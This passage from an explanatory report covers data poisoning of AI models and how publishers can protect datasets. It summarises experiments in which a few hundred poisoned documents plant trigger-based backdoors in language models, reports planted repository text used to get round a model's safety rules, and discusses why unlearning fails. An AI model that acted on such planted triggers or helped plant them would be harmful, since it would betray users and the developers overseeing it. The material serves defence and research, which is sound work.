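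The researchers measured gibberish by *perplexity*, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger phrase meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. With 250, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them amounted to 420,000 tokens:

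| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

### Why a fixed count matters more than a fixed percentage

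If 250 documents are enough to corrupt a model of any size, larger models are no safer than smaller ones. They would be safer if an attacker needed 0.1% of the text, because the attacker would have to plant 155,000 documents instead of 7,000. Larger models may even be more vulnerable, since a developer who collects more text collects it from more places where someone could have planted those 250 documents.

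A fixed count also makes spot checks ineffective. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million of them. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones, so a developer has to rely on automatic filters.

By contrast, a fixed number of corrupted records changes an average less as the dataset grows, because the genuine records dilute them. Replacing 250 traffic counts with the value 500 moves the mean by about 11 if the table has 10,000 rows, but by only 0.01 if it has 10 million. Clean documents probably don't dilute a backdoor in the same way because they don't contain the trigger phrase, so they don't teach the model to respond to it differently. Souly and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples, and this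 may offset the larger amount of clean text.

The pattern also held in their other experiments. They trained Pythia, a freely available model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the same switch. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to curves the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is hardly any growth.

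The number of poisoned examples needed to change a model can depend on its training settings. In one set of fine-tuning runs, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. A developer therefore cannot treat 250 as a safety threshold and assume that 200 false documents would be harmless in a different model with different settings.

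Anthropic argues that the result is of limited help to attackers, because the hard part is getting any document into a particular developer's training data, not writing enough of them. An attacker who could be sure of placing one web page could simply make that page longer. This is a fair point, and it suggests that a dataset's publisher or private holder should worry more about whether an outsider can alter any of the data than about what percentage they could alter.

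### Later tests and objections

Later work supports the idea that success depends on the number of poisoned examples for some behaviours, but not for all. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs in which a more complicated backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. But *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that success in giving a model a favourable attitude to a subject depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number.

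These results may be compatible. A change of attitude has to show up in ordinary answers, which clean examples also shape, so clean data can dilute it. Clean data doesn't dilute a backdoor with a rare trigger in the same way, because clean examples rarely contain the trigger. This explanation fits the experiments, but none of them tested it directly.

The main objection to the 250-document study is that the behaviour it planted was simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the result makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that producing gibberish is much simpler than, for example, stealing data. It also notes that leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, so the study does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in one of them. Souly and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Banerjee and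 Aarne go beyond the evidence when they write that the study suggests a small number of samples can poison language models "of any size".

Corrupted data has also reportedly affected a much larger model. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model on it. Users could then use the planted text to get around the model's safety rules. A single incident cannot establish how much text such an attack needs in general.

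Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the text used in initial training, so a few hundred false examples can be a noticeable share of the data. *PoisonForge* (2026) poisoned 1% of the fine-tuning data for 12 freely available language models. Eleven of them showed the planted bias more than 70% of the time in the setting where each was most vulnerable. Scores on standard tests fell by at most one percentage point. The poison's design mattered more than the model's size, so a developer cannot judge the danger from the percentage of poisoned data alone.

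### Images and instruments

Much of the evidence for images is reported as percentages of the training data. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested a backdoor in a program that locates objects in video, and found that the backdoor's success rose with the share of poisoned training images and levelled off once that share passed 0.9%. Because the experiment used only one dataset size, its results cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned images from the effect of their number.

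*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues for measuring poisoned data by count rather than as a share of the training set. It concludes from earlier studies that a backdoor in an image classifier takes about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million, which is 2–4% of the smaller set and 0.02–0.04% of the larger one. The paper attributes this to repetition, since training usually passes over the data three to five times. The model therefore processes 250 poisoned images a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however many clean images the set contains.

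This matters for hospitals that pool their scans. A shared dataset may contain millions of images from dozens of institutions, and one employee could add a few hundred false ones over several weeks or months. However, the analysis did not involve new training runs, and its figures are approximate.

None of these experiments used readings from instruments such as thermometers. The closest case is the accidental error over Ethiopia, which affected a far larger share of the region's 06:00 records than the shares of training data used to plant backdoors in language models. GraphCast probably learned little from the error because nothing in the preceding weather predicted the false warmth, and records from the other mornings contradicted it.

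### False facts in text

Unlike a backdoor, a false fact needs no trigger, but it has to compete with whatever else the training text contains on the same subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) therefore defines the dose as the share of statements that are false. Its experiments continue training a language model on true and false versions of the same statements, and vary the false share from 10% to 100%.

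By this measure, a well-known fact is hard to displace because so many pages repeat it. An obscure official figure may be much easier to displace. The number of crashes at one junction in 2019, for example, might appear only in the city's table, so a single altered cell could be a model's only source for it. Publishers therefore should not assume that their least-read tables need the least protection.

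A model may learn a false statement from its training data even when the statement is labelled as false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports training models on documents that made false claims but carried clear notices saying so. When asked directly, the models could tell that the documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true. The notices reduced this effect for outrageous claims but not for plausible ones. If a publisher leaves a wrong figure online beneath a correction notice, a model trained on the page may still learn the wrong figure.

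### Whether further training removes the effect

The cheapest response for a developer who discovers poisoned records after training is to continue training on clean data and hope the effect fades.

Later training on clean data sometimes nearly eliminates a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues poisoned only the beginning of a fine-tuning run, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Clean text was less effective when they continued Pythia's pretraining, where the backdoor weakened slowly and at different speeds for reasons they could not explain.

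Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers reduced its success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 almost eliminated it in Pythia. But the researchers could write these examples because they knew that the backdoor made the models switch to German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could do so only by luck or by training against every kind of bad behaviour. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models. They did not test whether the 250-document backdoor would survive all the steps that turn a language model into a commercial chatbot.

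### Unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, with much less computation than retraining it. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data.

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) describes an early method that repaired the damage from swapped image labels in 20.8 seconds, about a hundred times faster than retraining. Swapped labels cause general damage, and other kinds of poisoning have been harder to undo.

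*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on film reviews. The conditions were unusually favourable, because each method received a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. No method consistently did as well as retraining without the poisoned records.

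General damage was again the easiest to repair. Poisoning 1.5% of the training images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%, and poisoning 2.5% lowered it to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised accuracy to 87.7% and 86.7% respectively, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. The same treatment usually failed to remove targeted errors, even though the model's overall accuracy was high. Another method, which runs the training steps for the poisoned records in reverse, left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among its ten categories when the researchers used it against general damage.

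A common test of unlearning was also misleading. It checks whether an outsider can still tell that a record was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. In a stricter test, Pawelczyk and colleagues added slight random noise to some of the training records and found that the model often still responded to that particular noise after unlearning.

Tests on simpler models support two proposed explanations for the failures. First, poisoned records move a model's weights further than ordinary records do, so a small amount of extra training cannot move them back. Second, poisoned records move the weights in a direction that clean records barely affect. Further training on clean records therefore improves the model in other respects but leaves the planted error in place, much as extra clean text fails to dilute a backdoor.

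The models in that study were small, but other work also gives reason for caution. *MUBox* (2025), which compared unlearning methods on images, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes defences that developers can apply after training and notes that these defences require access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data. A business that rents a model over the internet often lacks this access.

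### Retraining from a clean version

Retraining from scratch removes the effect of the poisoned records if the developer has found all of them. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that a developer may have identified only some. The rest stay in the dataset and plant the same backdoor in the new model. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and an attacker planted 600, finding half would leave 300, which is still enough. Retraining on a copy of the dataset from before the attack avoids this problem because nobody has to identify the poisoned records.

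A model trained on the city's table might take a few minutes to retrain on a laptop, but a language model takes far more computation. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, the largest model in the 250-document study took about 2 × 10²² operations, some 470 times as many as the smallest. The attacker's task was the same for both models, but the computation needed to retrain them rose with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text.

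Training the largest model would take about 14,000 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, or roughly $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would cost a hundred times as much, or $3.5 million, before any staff time, fine-tuning or testing. Organisations that had built on the old model would also have to repeat their work. If GraphCast needed retraining, for example, NOAA would have to rebuild AIGFS from the new version and test it again.

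All of this requires a clean earlier version of the dataset. The developer needs to have kept snapshots, and somebody has to know when the false records arrived. If an officer had been filing false crash reports for three years, last month's snapshot of the collision table would contain false reports too.

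## Collecting and storing data so that false records stay out

Whether a clean version of a dataset exists depends mostly on what its publisher or private holder did before anyone else saw the data.

### Checks at collection

Suppose the imaginary city lets drivers report collisions online. It can require each driver to confirm a phone number, which gives staff someone to call about a doubtful report and makes it harder for one person to pose as many. It can also limit how many reports it accepts from each person, though this protects much better against large numbers of false reports than against targeted attacks. If the limit is two a month, someone who wants to file 250 false reports in a month needs 125 identities. But five false reports may be enough to change a model's prediction for one junction, and filing those takes only three identities.

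The city can also reject impossible values, such as a date in the future or a location outside its borders. A value that breaks a legal limit may still be true. Drivers aged 14 do sometimes crash, for example, so the city should have someone check such a report instead of deleting it.

Limits on sources and limits on values work better together. In the earlier traffic example, changing a share *e* of the counts to a value *v* moved the mean *m* by *e*(*v* − *m*). If no sensor supplies more than a share *s* of the counts, and the city rejects any count above *L*, one corrupt sensor can raise the mean by at most *s*(*L* − *m*). With 100 equally active sensors, a limit of 150 vehicles an hour and a mean of 50, the largest increase is 0.01 × (150 − 50) = 1 vehicle an hour, or 2%. Without the limit on values, one sensor could raise the mean by any amount. The ring road carries 500 vehicles an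 hour, so it would need a higher limit.

*Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, warns that standard quality checks are not enough, because they are designed to catch accidental errors and an attacker can choose values that pass. ECMWF's check on Ethiopian temperatures let false values through even without an attacker. Strict checks, like trimming, also delete rare but genuine records. OWASP suggests using two thresholds, one for removing extreme records automatically and one for sending moderately odd records to a person to investigate.

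A plausible lie will pass all of these checks, and the best way to catch one is to compare it with an independent source. The city could compare its serious crashes with hospital admissions, which would also expose crashes that someone had left out of the table. An insurer's records would add little if the insurer had copied them from the police report, because they would not be independent. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend a similar comparison for material from the web, where a developer might trust a caption only if many different sites attach it to the same image.

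### When the public supplies the records

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency, collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, and publishes many of them in a database. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) reports about 6.6 million complaints for 2025, up from 352,400 in 2019. Complaints about credit reports and similar consumer reports made up 88% of the 2025 total. The agency attributes much of the growth to credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI agents, which it says help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

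The people behind these complaints apparently want to improve credit scores, not corrupt AI, but a model trained on the database would learn from false complaints either way.

It is unclear how many complaints are false. Companies returned about 469,800 as suspected fraud, or 8% of those the CFPB sent out. One credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns. Either it attracted far more fraud than thousands of other companies, or it used a looser definition of fraud. The CFPB acknowledges that companies have used the categories for returning complaints differently. The agency does not publish complaints returned as suspected fraud, so companies have some control over which complaints about them the public can see.

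Companies reported correcting a record or providing some other non-monetary relief for 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received. This suggests many people had a real problem, but doesn't prove it. According to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, credit repair firms often use automated disputes to clog investigations and get accurate but unfavourable entries removed.

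In February 2026, the CFPB added several pages of warnings to its complaint form. National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* reports that people must now attest that their complaint is true and provide identifying details. The agency has since required anyone who creates an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number. It also plans to check postal addresses and has considered limiting how many complaints can come from one phone number or internet address.

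These measures can also exclude honest people. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, told National Mortgage News that a limit per phone number would hurt poor households in which several adults share a line. A limit per internet address would affect people who complain from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. Verification is harder for the many older people who rely on shared devices or on help from relatives. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) adds that even people complaining about a mortgage see the warnings about credit reports. Critics of the changes made these predictions, which do not measure how many people gave up.

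Excluding honest people can make a dataset less accurate even if every remaining record is true. Suppose 1,000 people have a genuine complaint, and 200 of them share a phone. If checks for false reports turn away half of those 200 but only 5% of the others, the dataset will contain 100 complaints from people who share a phone and 760 from everyone else. The first group's share falls from 20% to 12%, and a model trained on the data will underestimate that group's problems. A publisher can reduce this bias by accepting unverified reports and labelling them, so that each developer can decide whether to use them.

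On August 14, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of what had happened to them (Orrick, *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations*, 2026). The CFPB explained that it does not verify these accounts and cannot do so in practice. Ending publication keeps new false accounts away from developers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking new accounts for suspicious patterns. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using the accounts in his own reporting to find wider problems. More human review might have been an alternative, but WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut the complaints team by 40% from its size in early 2025.

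### Controls in storage

Once the city has accepted a report, it has to prevent anyone from secretly changing it. One useful rule is that nobody can approve a record they entered or edited. An intruder who steals one clerk's password can then propose a false change but cannot complete it. The UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026) recommends giving people access according to their role, and describes a platform at the environment department that can restrict access to particular tables and columns. On such a system, a clerk who corrects street names could not change the severity of a crash. The approval rule fails if the approver doesn't check the change, if the editor and approver collude, or if an administrator can give one account the right to both edit and approve.

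The city should also keep each original report unchanged and store any correction as a new version. NSA and its partners recommend this even for routine changes, such as cropping an image. If someone falsifies a later version, staff can compare it with the original and restore the correct value. This does not help if the original was false. Keeping originals can also conflict with a duty to delete personal data, so the city should store drivers' names separately from the crash details and delete only the names when necessary.

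An *append-only log* is a list of changes that people can add to but cannot edit. To make tampering detectable, each entry can include a hash of the entry before it. If *H* is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If an intruder rewrites entry 500, its hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 501. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the city should regularly send the latest hash to an outside auditor. A rewritten log would not match the auditor's copy. The agencies also want each person who revises data to sign the revision, which makes it harder to blame a colleague for it.

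But a log is useful only if someone reads it. OWASP suggests looking for changes made outside office hours. The city could also look for edits to records of crashes from years ago, or edits by someone who helped design the junction where the crash happened.

Backups protect against an intruder who destroys or rewrites both the database and the log. The accounts that run the main system must not be able to change the backups, or the intruder could corrupt them too. The UK government says The National Archives has put new emphasis on unalterable backups, particularly in response to incidents such as the October 2023 cyberattack on the British Library.

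Backups also preserve any false records that were already in the database, so the city should keep old backups for years. Ten years of monthly copies of a small, five-megabyte table take up only 600 megabytes.

### The authorised insider

None of these controls stops a police officer from filing a false report in the normal way. The officer's identity is genuine, the values are plausible, and the approver was not at the roadside. The log and backups then preserve the false report. If the city later discovers one false report, it can use these records to find everything else that officer submitted.

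To find the first false report, the city could choose records at random and investigate them independently, for example by calling the drivers. If it checks a share *q* of the records and always recognises a false one, its chance of finding at least one of *n* false records is about 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ:

| Share of records checked | 5 false records | 50 false records | 250 false records |
|---|---|---|---|
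| 1% | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even a small audit is likely to expose someone who falsifies hundreds of reports, but an officer who wants to protect one junction may need to falsify only five. The city should therefore check a larger share of records where a few false ones would matter most, such as at junctions with few reports. It can also rotate officers so that no junction's record depends on one person.

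### Delaying the release

In a frontrunning attack, someone submits false reports just before the export. The city can guard against this by closing the month's file and reviewing it before release. Nobody should be able to edit the file during the review, or an attacker could change rows the reviewer had already approved.

Varying the export date is less useful for this table. It works for Wikipedia because volunteers soon correct most false edits. If nobody is reviewing the city's reports, a false one will still be in the database at the next export, whatever the date. The NSA and its partners recommend both delay and random ordering for snapshots of sites like Wikipedia, but warn that these methods depend on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit. A subtle change may look valid to a person and still affect a model.

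How much a delay matters depends on how people use the data. With a two-week review, a crash reported just before the monthly cut-off appears after 14 days instead of immediately, and one reported just after the cut-off appears after about 44 days instead of 30. The delay hardly affects a model trained on ten years of crashes, but it would make the data useless for an app that warns drivers about blocked roads. The UK government's guidelines similarly suggest real-time data for detecting fraud but monthly updates for strategic planning.

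A publisher can offer both a live feed, labelled as unreviewed, and a reviewed snapshot for training. The feed remains exposed to last-minute false reports, but a system that only retrieves from it can recover once the record is corrected. The publisher must also make the snapshot easy to find, since a developer in a hurry may otherwise train on the feed.

### The special problems of private datasets

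Private holders can use all of these controls, but a larger share of the people who could corrupt their data may work for them. OWASP points out that AI developers need real data, whereas ordinary software teams can often test with invented data. Engineers, contractors and the outside software they use may therefore have access to sensitive training records, and software that someone has tampered with could alter those records.

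OWASP recommends separate storage areas for data from outside, data in preparation and data ready for training, each with its own restrictions. Engineers who only need to read the data should not be able to change it. The holder should run its last checks inside the training area, where the fewest people can make changes, because checks cannot detect changes made after they run.

*Labellers* attach the answers that a model learns from, such as "fracture" or "no fracture" on an X-ray. A dishonest labeller can falsify these answers without breaking into the system, because the job requires access to them. The dataset's holder can send a random sample of the scans to a second labeller, and can mix in scans that specialists have already diagnosed. These checks should expose anyone who mislabels many scans. But if a second labeller checks a tenth of the scans and the first has falsified 50, only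 about five disagreements will result from the false labels, and they may look like ordinary differences of opinion.

When a company buys data, it also depends on the seller's controls. OWASP recommends examining a supplier's security and putting warranties in the contract, but notes that suppliers can make false or incomplete claims about provenance. NSA and its partners urge buyers to consider requiring a certificate that the data contains no *known* compromised material, but a supplier that has barely checked its data could truthfully sign one. The buyer should also digitally sign the file and keep it exactly as it arrived, so that it can later tell whether a false record came from the supplier or from the buyer's own staff.

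Some companies retrain their models on feedback from users, which lets outsiders add records to an otherwise private dataset. OWASP gives the example of someone who creates fake accounts and posts positive reviews so that a system recommends a product more often. NSA and its partners advise protecting feedback as carefully as any other training data. A company can store feedback separately, limit how much each account contributes, and review it before training. The company can usually be stricter than the CFPB because it has no legal duty to respond to everyone, but it still risks learning mainly from the customers who find verification easiest.

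Finally, the holder of a private dataset can partly make up for the lack of outside readers by giving an independent auditor read-only access. The auditor can also keep old copies of the data and the hashes from the log, so that no employee can rewrite every version.

### Why secrecy does not keep data true

Official guidance on securing AI data often recommends *encryption*, which makes data unreadable without a secret key. Encryption can keep a thief from reading patients' records, and some forms also reveal whether someone without the key has altered the encrypted file. But an authorised clerk can still enter a false record, and the system will encrypt it like any other.

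Removing names and other identifying details protects patients, but it can make a false record harder to trace to whoever submitted it. Data holders that remove these details should keep the link between records and submitters in a separate, restricted file.

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718 and a smaller ε means more privacy. This also limits the effect of one false record. But for *k* records the limit becomes *e*^(*k*ε), so the protection weakens quickly as the number of false records grows. If ε is 1, one record can change a probability by a factor of up to 2.7, and five records by a factor of up to 148. Lowering ε strengthens the protection but requires more noise,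 which makes the model less accurate.

### Training on several holders' data

Hospitals that cannot share patients' records can still train a model together through *federated learning*. A coordinator sends the current model to every hospital, and each hospital trains it on its own records and sends back the updated weights. The coordinator combines these updates into a new model and repeats the process. The UK government recommends the method for learning from scattered datasets, and cites the NHS's view that it allows research without gathering patient records in one place.

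When hospitals train a model together through federated learning, the coordinator sees only their model updates, so it cannot check their records for false ones. An unusual update may come from a corrupt hospital or from an honest one with unusual patients. OWASP warns, as general guidance without reporting experiments, that federated learning gives attackers more opportunities for poisoning because some participants may be malicious.

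Suppose nine hospitals each send a change of +0.1 to one of the model's weights, and a corrupt tenth hospital sends −5. The average change is (0.9 − 5)/10 = −0.41, so the corrupt hospital outweighs the other nine. If the coordinator caps each change at 0.2 in either direction, the average becomes (0.9 − 0.2)/10 = +0.07. The corrupt hospital can still push the weight down slightly in every round, and the cap also reduces the influence of an honest children's hospital whose patients differ from those of the other hospitals.

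Protecting patients' privacy can make this check harder. A dishonest coordinator may be able to reconstruct some records from a hospital's updates. NSA and its partners therefore recommend *secure multi-party computation*, which lets the hospitals calculate their combined update without revealing any individual one. The coordinator then cannot see which hospital sent the −5, and cannot cap it unless the hospitals build the cap into the shared calculation.

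The hospitals can agree to use the same controls on collection and storage, and allow an auditor to inspect the records on site. The coordinator can also retrain the model, leaving out one hospital's data each time, and compare the results. With ten hospitals, this takes ten extra training runs, and a backdoor could still go unnoticed if none of the test scans contained its trigger.

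## Releasing data so that users can detect tampering

Once the imaginary city has reviewed its November collision file, it can release the file so that anyone can check whether a copy matches the original. This costs little and needs only common software. It is harder to protect the signing key and to make sure users hear about corrections.

### A release, step by step

1. The city fixes the file format. It settles the order of the rows, the way it writes dates and decimals, and the invisible characters that end each line. Otherwise, two exports of the same records can have different hashes, and users will learn to ignore mismatches.
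2. It computes a cryptographic hash of each file.
3. It lists the hashes in a *manifest*, a short text file that also gives the dataset's name, version, release date and previous version.
4. It signs the manifest with its secret key. One signature covers every file, because a changed file would no longer match the hash in the manifest, and a changed manifest would no longer match the signature.
5. It publishes the matching verification key somewhere other than the data portal, such as in the city's printed gazette or on the national archive's website.
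6. It keeps old versions available, each with its own signed manifest.

A developer who downloads the file checks the manifest's signature, computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. This also works for large datasets. At about 100 bytes per file, a manifest for the 65,000 files in ECMWF's training edition of ERA5 would be only 6.5 megabytes.

The manifest needs a version and a date. Without them, an attacker could pass off last year's table as this year's, because its signature would still be valid.

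### What one changed digit does

Suppose the city publishes this small CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns:

```
junction,crashes
14,3
27,8
31,5
```

Someone changes the 8 to a 3 so that junction 27 looks safer. A toy hash, simple enough to work out with a calculator, reveals the change. The hash starts with a total of zero and goes through the nine digits in order. For each digit, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the digit, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The original table gives 1415 and the altered one gives 2055.

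The toy is useless against an attacker, because it has only 9,973 possible results. Someone could keep adjusting other cells until a false table also gave 1415, which would take about ten thousand attempts. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, or about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches a given one. It also mixes its input much more thoroughly, as files of one or two characters show:

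| Content of the file | First 16 of the 64 characters of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The digit 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| The digit 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |
| The digit 1 and a line break | 4355a46b19d348dc |

The last row shows why the file format should be settled before computing the hash. If a spreadsheet program adds a line break when it saves a file, the hash changes as completely as it would after deliberate tampering. The hash also doesn't indicate how large or important a change was, so a user who finds a mismatch has to compare the two files to learn what changed.

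### Hashes, signatures and keys

Many publishers put a file's hash on the same web page as the file. Users can detect a damaged download or an altered third-party copy by computing its hash and comparing it with the one on the publisher's page. They can't detect tampering this way if an intruder takes over the server, because the intruder can replace the file and post a matching hash.

Signing the manifest solves this problem as long as the secret key is not kept on the portal. The city signs with the secret key and publishes a verification key, which can check signatures but not make them. An intruder on the portal can alter the file and the manifest but cannot sign the altered manifest.

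| What the attacker controls | Hash beside the file | Signature, with the verification key published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A third-party copy | Detects the change if the user checks the city's page | Detects the change |
| The city's portal | Fails | Detects the change |
| The portal and every place that publishes the key | Fails | Works only for users who saved the earlier key |
| The secret key | Fails | Fails |

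Attackers do steal signing keys. In 2023, intruders whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key created in 2016 to forge login credentials and read email at US government agencies. The forgeries worked because the systems that checked them still accepted the old key.

The city can keep its signing key in a device that signs files without releasing the key, disconnect that device from the portal, and require two officials to approve each use. It should not let the portal sign uploads automatically. If it did, someone who stole an uploader's password could get a genuine signature on a false file without stealing the key.

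If a thief gets the key, the city has to withdraw it, which casts doubt on everything the city ever signed with it. Users can still rely on manifests from before the theft if an outside archive or auditor stored each manifest's hash on the day of release. This record also helps against a publisher that alters data and then signs it.

NSA and its partner agencies encourage organisations to use trusted certificate authorities, which are companies or public bodies that confirm who owns each key. To defend against split-view poisoning, they also tell people who maintain lists of web addresses to download the listed material periodically and check that it hasn't changed. The city could do the same for its own portal by using an outside computer to download the public file every hour and check its hash.

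Holders of private data can sign it for each recipient, so that the record of what the recipient received does not depend only on the recipient's signature. The agencies also want developers to verify a stored database's certificate each time they train on it. If the check fails, developers should stop the training run and audit the whole database for changes.

### Hash trees for large datasets

Someone who needs only one record from a large file must download the whole file to check it against a single hash. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The publisher hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the *root*, remains. The publisher signs only the root.

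With eight records, the first round gives eight hashes, the second four, the third two and the fourth one. To prove that record 3 belongs to the signed set, the publisher supplies the hash of record 4, the joint hash of records 1 and 2, and the joint hash of records 5 to 8. The user hashes record 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final value matches the signed root. If someone had altered record 3, its hash and every value computed from it would differ, including the final one.

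Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. A dataset of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. If each record were a kilobyte long, a user could check one record by downloading less than two kilobytes, plus the signed root, instead of a gigabyte. This suits retrieval, where an AI agent may want a single row.

Trees also help users find changes. If two versions of a dataset have different roots, a user can compare the two hashes directly below each root, follow the one that differs, and repeat this to reach a single altered record after 20 levels. This works only if the records keep their positions. A new row inserted near the top shifts every row after it, so a publisher should add new records at the end or sort them by a permanent identifier.

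The proof shows that a record is in the signed set, but not that the user has received every record in the set. A middleman who wants a junction to look safe can pass on five genuine crash records and withhold a sixth. The signed manifest should therefore give the total number of records, and perhaps the number for each junction.

For private data, a hash tree lets a hospital prove to an auditor that one record was in its training set without showing the others. However, the proof includes the hash of a neighbouring record. If that record is short and predictable, such as a date and a diagnosis, the auditor could hash every likely combination until one matched. The hospital can prevent this by attaching a long random number to each record before hashing it.

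### Live feeds and APIs

Many publishers also offer data through an *API*, an interface that returns only the records a program requests. The reply depends on the request and when it is made, so there is no fixed file to sign. An encrypted web connection lets the developer verify that the reply came from the publisher's server and wasn't changed in transit. But once the developer has saved the reply, they can't prove this to a colleague or check it again a year later.

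The city can sign each reply instead. The signature has to cover the question and the time as well as the answer. Otherwise, a middleman could answer a question about junction 27 with the city's signed reply about junction 14, or with a reply from 2019. In a continuous feed, each message also needs a serial number so that users can tell when a message is missing.

The Randomness Beacon, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes a new random number every minute with the time, a signature and a hash that links it to the previous one. If NIST replaced an old number, the links would break and reveal the change. Since July 2025, Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered a service that lets receivers check whether its navigation messages are genuine.

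Signing every reply is a security risk because the key has to be on a computer that answers the public all day. As a compromise, the city builds a hash tree each night from all its reviewed records and signs the root with the key it keeps offline. The API then returns each record with its 640-byte proof and needs no key. A second key on the server can sign records that arrived since midnight, which the city labels as provisional. If an intruder steals the second key, the reviewed records are still safe.

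A developer who trains on data from an API should save the responses as a snapshot, then hash and sign it. This creates a record of the training data that others can check for changes, though it doesn't prove what the data provider originally sent.

### Formats that carry hashes and version notes

A hash is more useful if software can find it automatically. US agencies describe their datasets for Data.gov in a format called DCAT-US. Version 3.0 of the format has fields for a file's *checksum* (which can be a cryptographic hash), the dataset's version, notes on what changed, and a link to the previous version. Version 1.1, which is about a decade old, has no checksum field.

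Croissant is a format for describing machine learning datasets that the industry consortium MLCommons introduced in 2024. A Croissant description lists each file's address, format and SHA-256 hash, and the meaning of each column, so that a training program can load the data and check it in one operation. A publisher can also mark a dataset as live to warn users that its content will change.

Fields for hashes are not always filled in correctly. In 2024, the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face automatically generated Croissant descriptions that contained a link to a programmers' discussion where the repository's hash should have been.

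A hash in a catalogue does not replace a signature. An intruder who controlled an agency's site could change both the file and the hash in its description, and Data.gov would copy the false hash at its next update. Someone who had kept the earlier description could notice the change, but would not know whether the agency had made it.

The US Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025) recommends several practices that make such differences easier to explain. It advises publishers to update their documentation with every release, keep it under version control, and give datasets *persistent identifiers*, which continue to work when web addresses change. It also recommends publishing both raw and processed versions where possible, which would let an outsider repeat the processing and check whether the results match. The document's summary does not list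 signing among its practices.

### A public body that signs its files

The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes federal laws, regulations and other official documents on its website govinfo, and digitally signs many of the PDF files. Readers' software can check whether anyone has changed a signed file since GPO signed it. A developer could check a million such files without contacting GPO.

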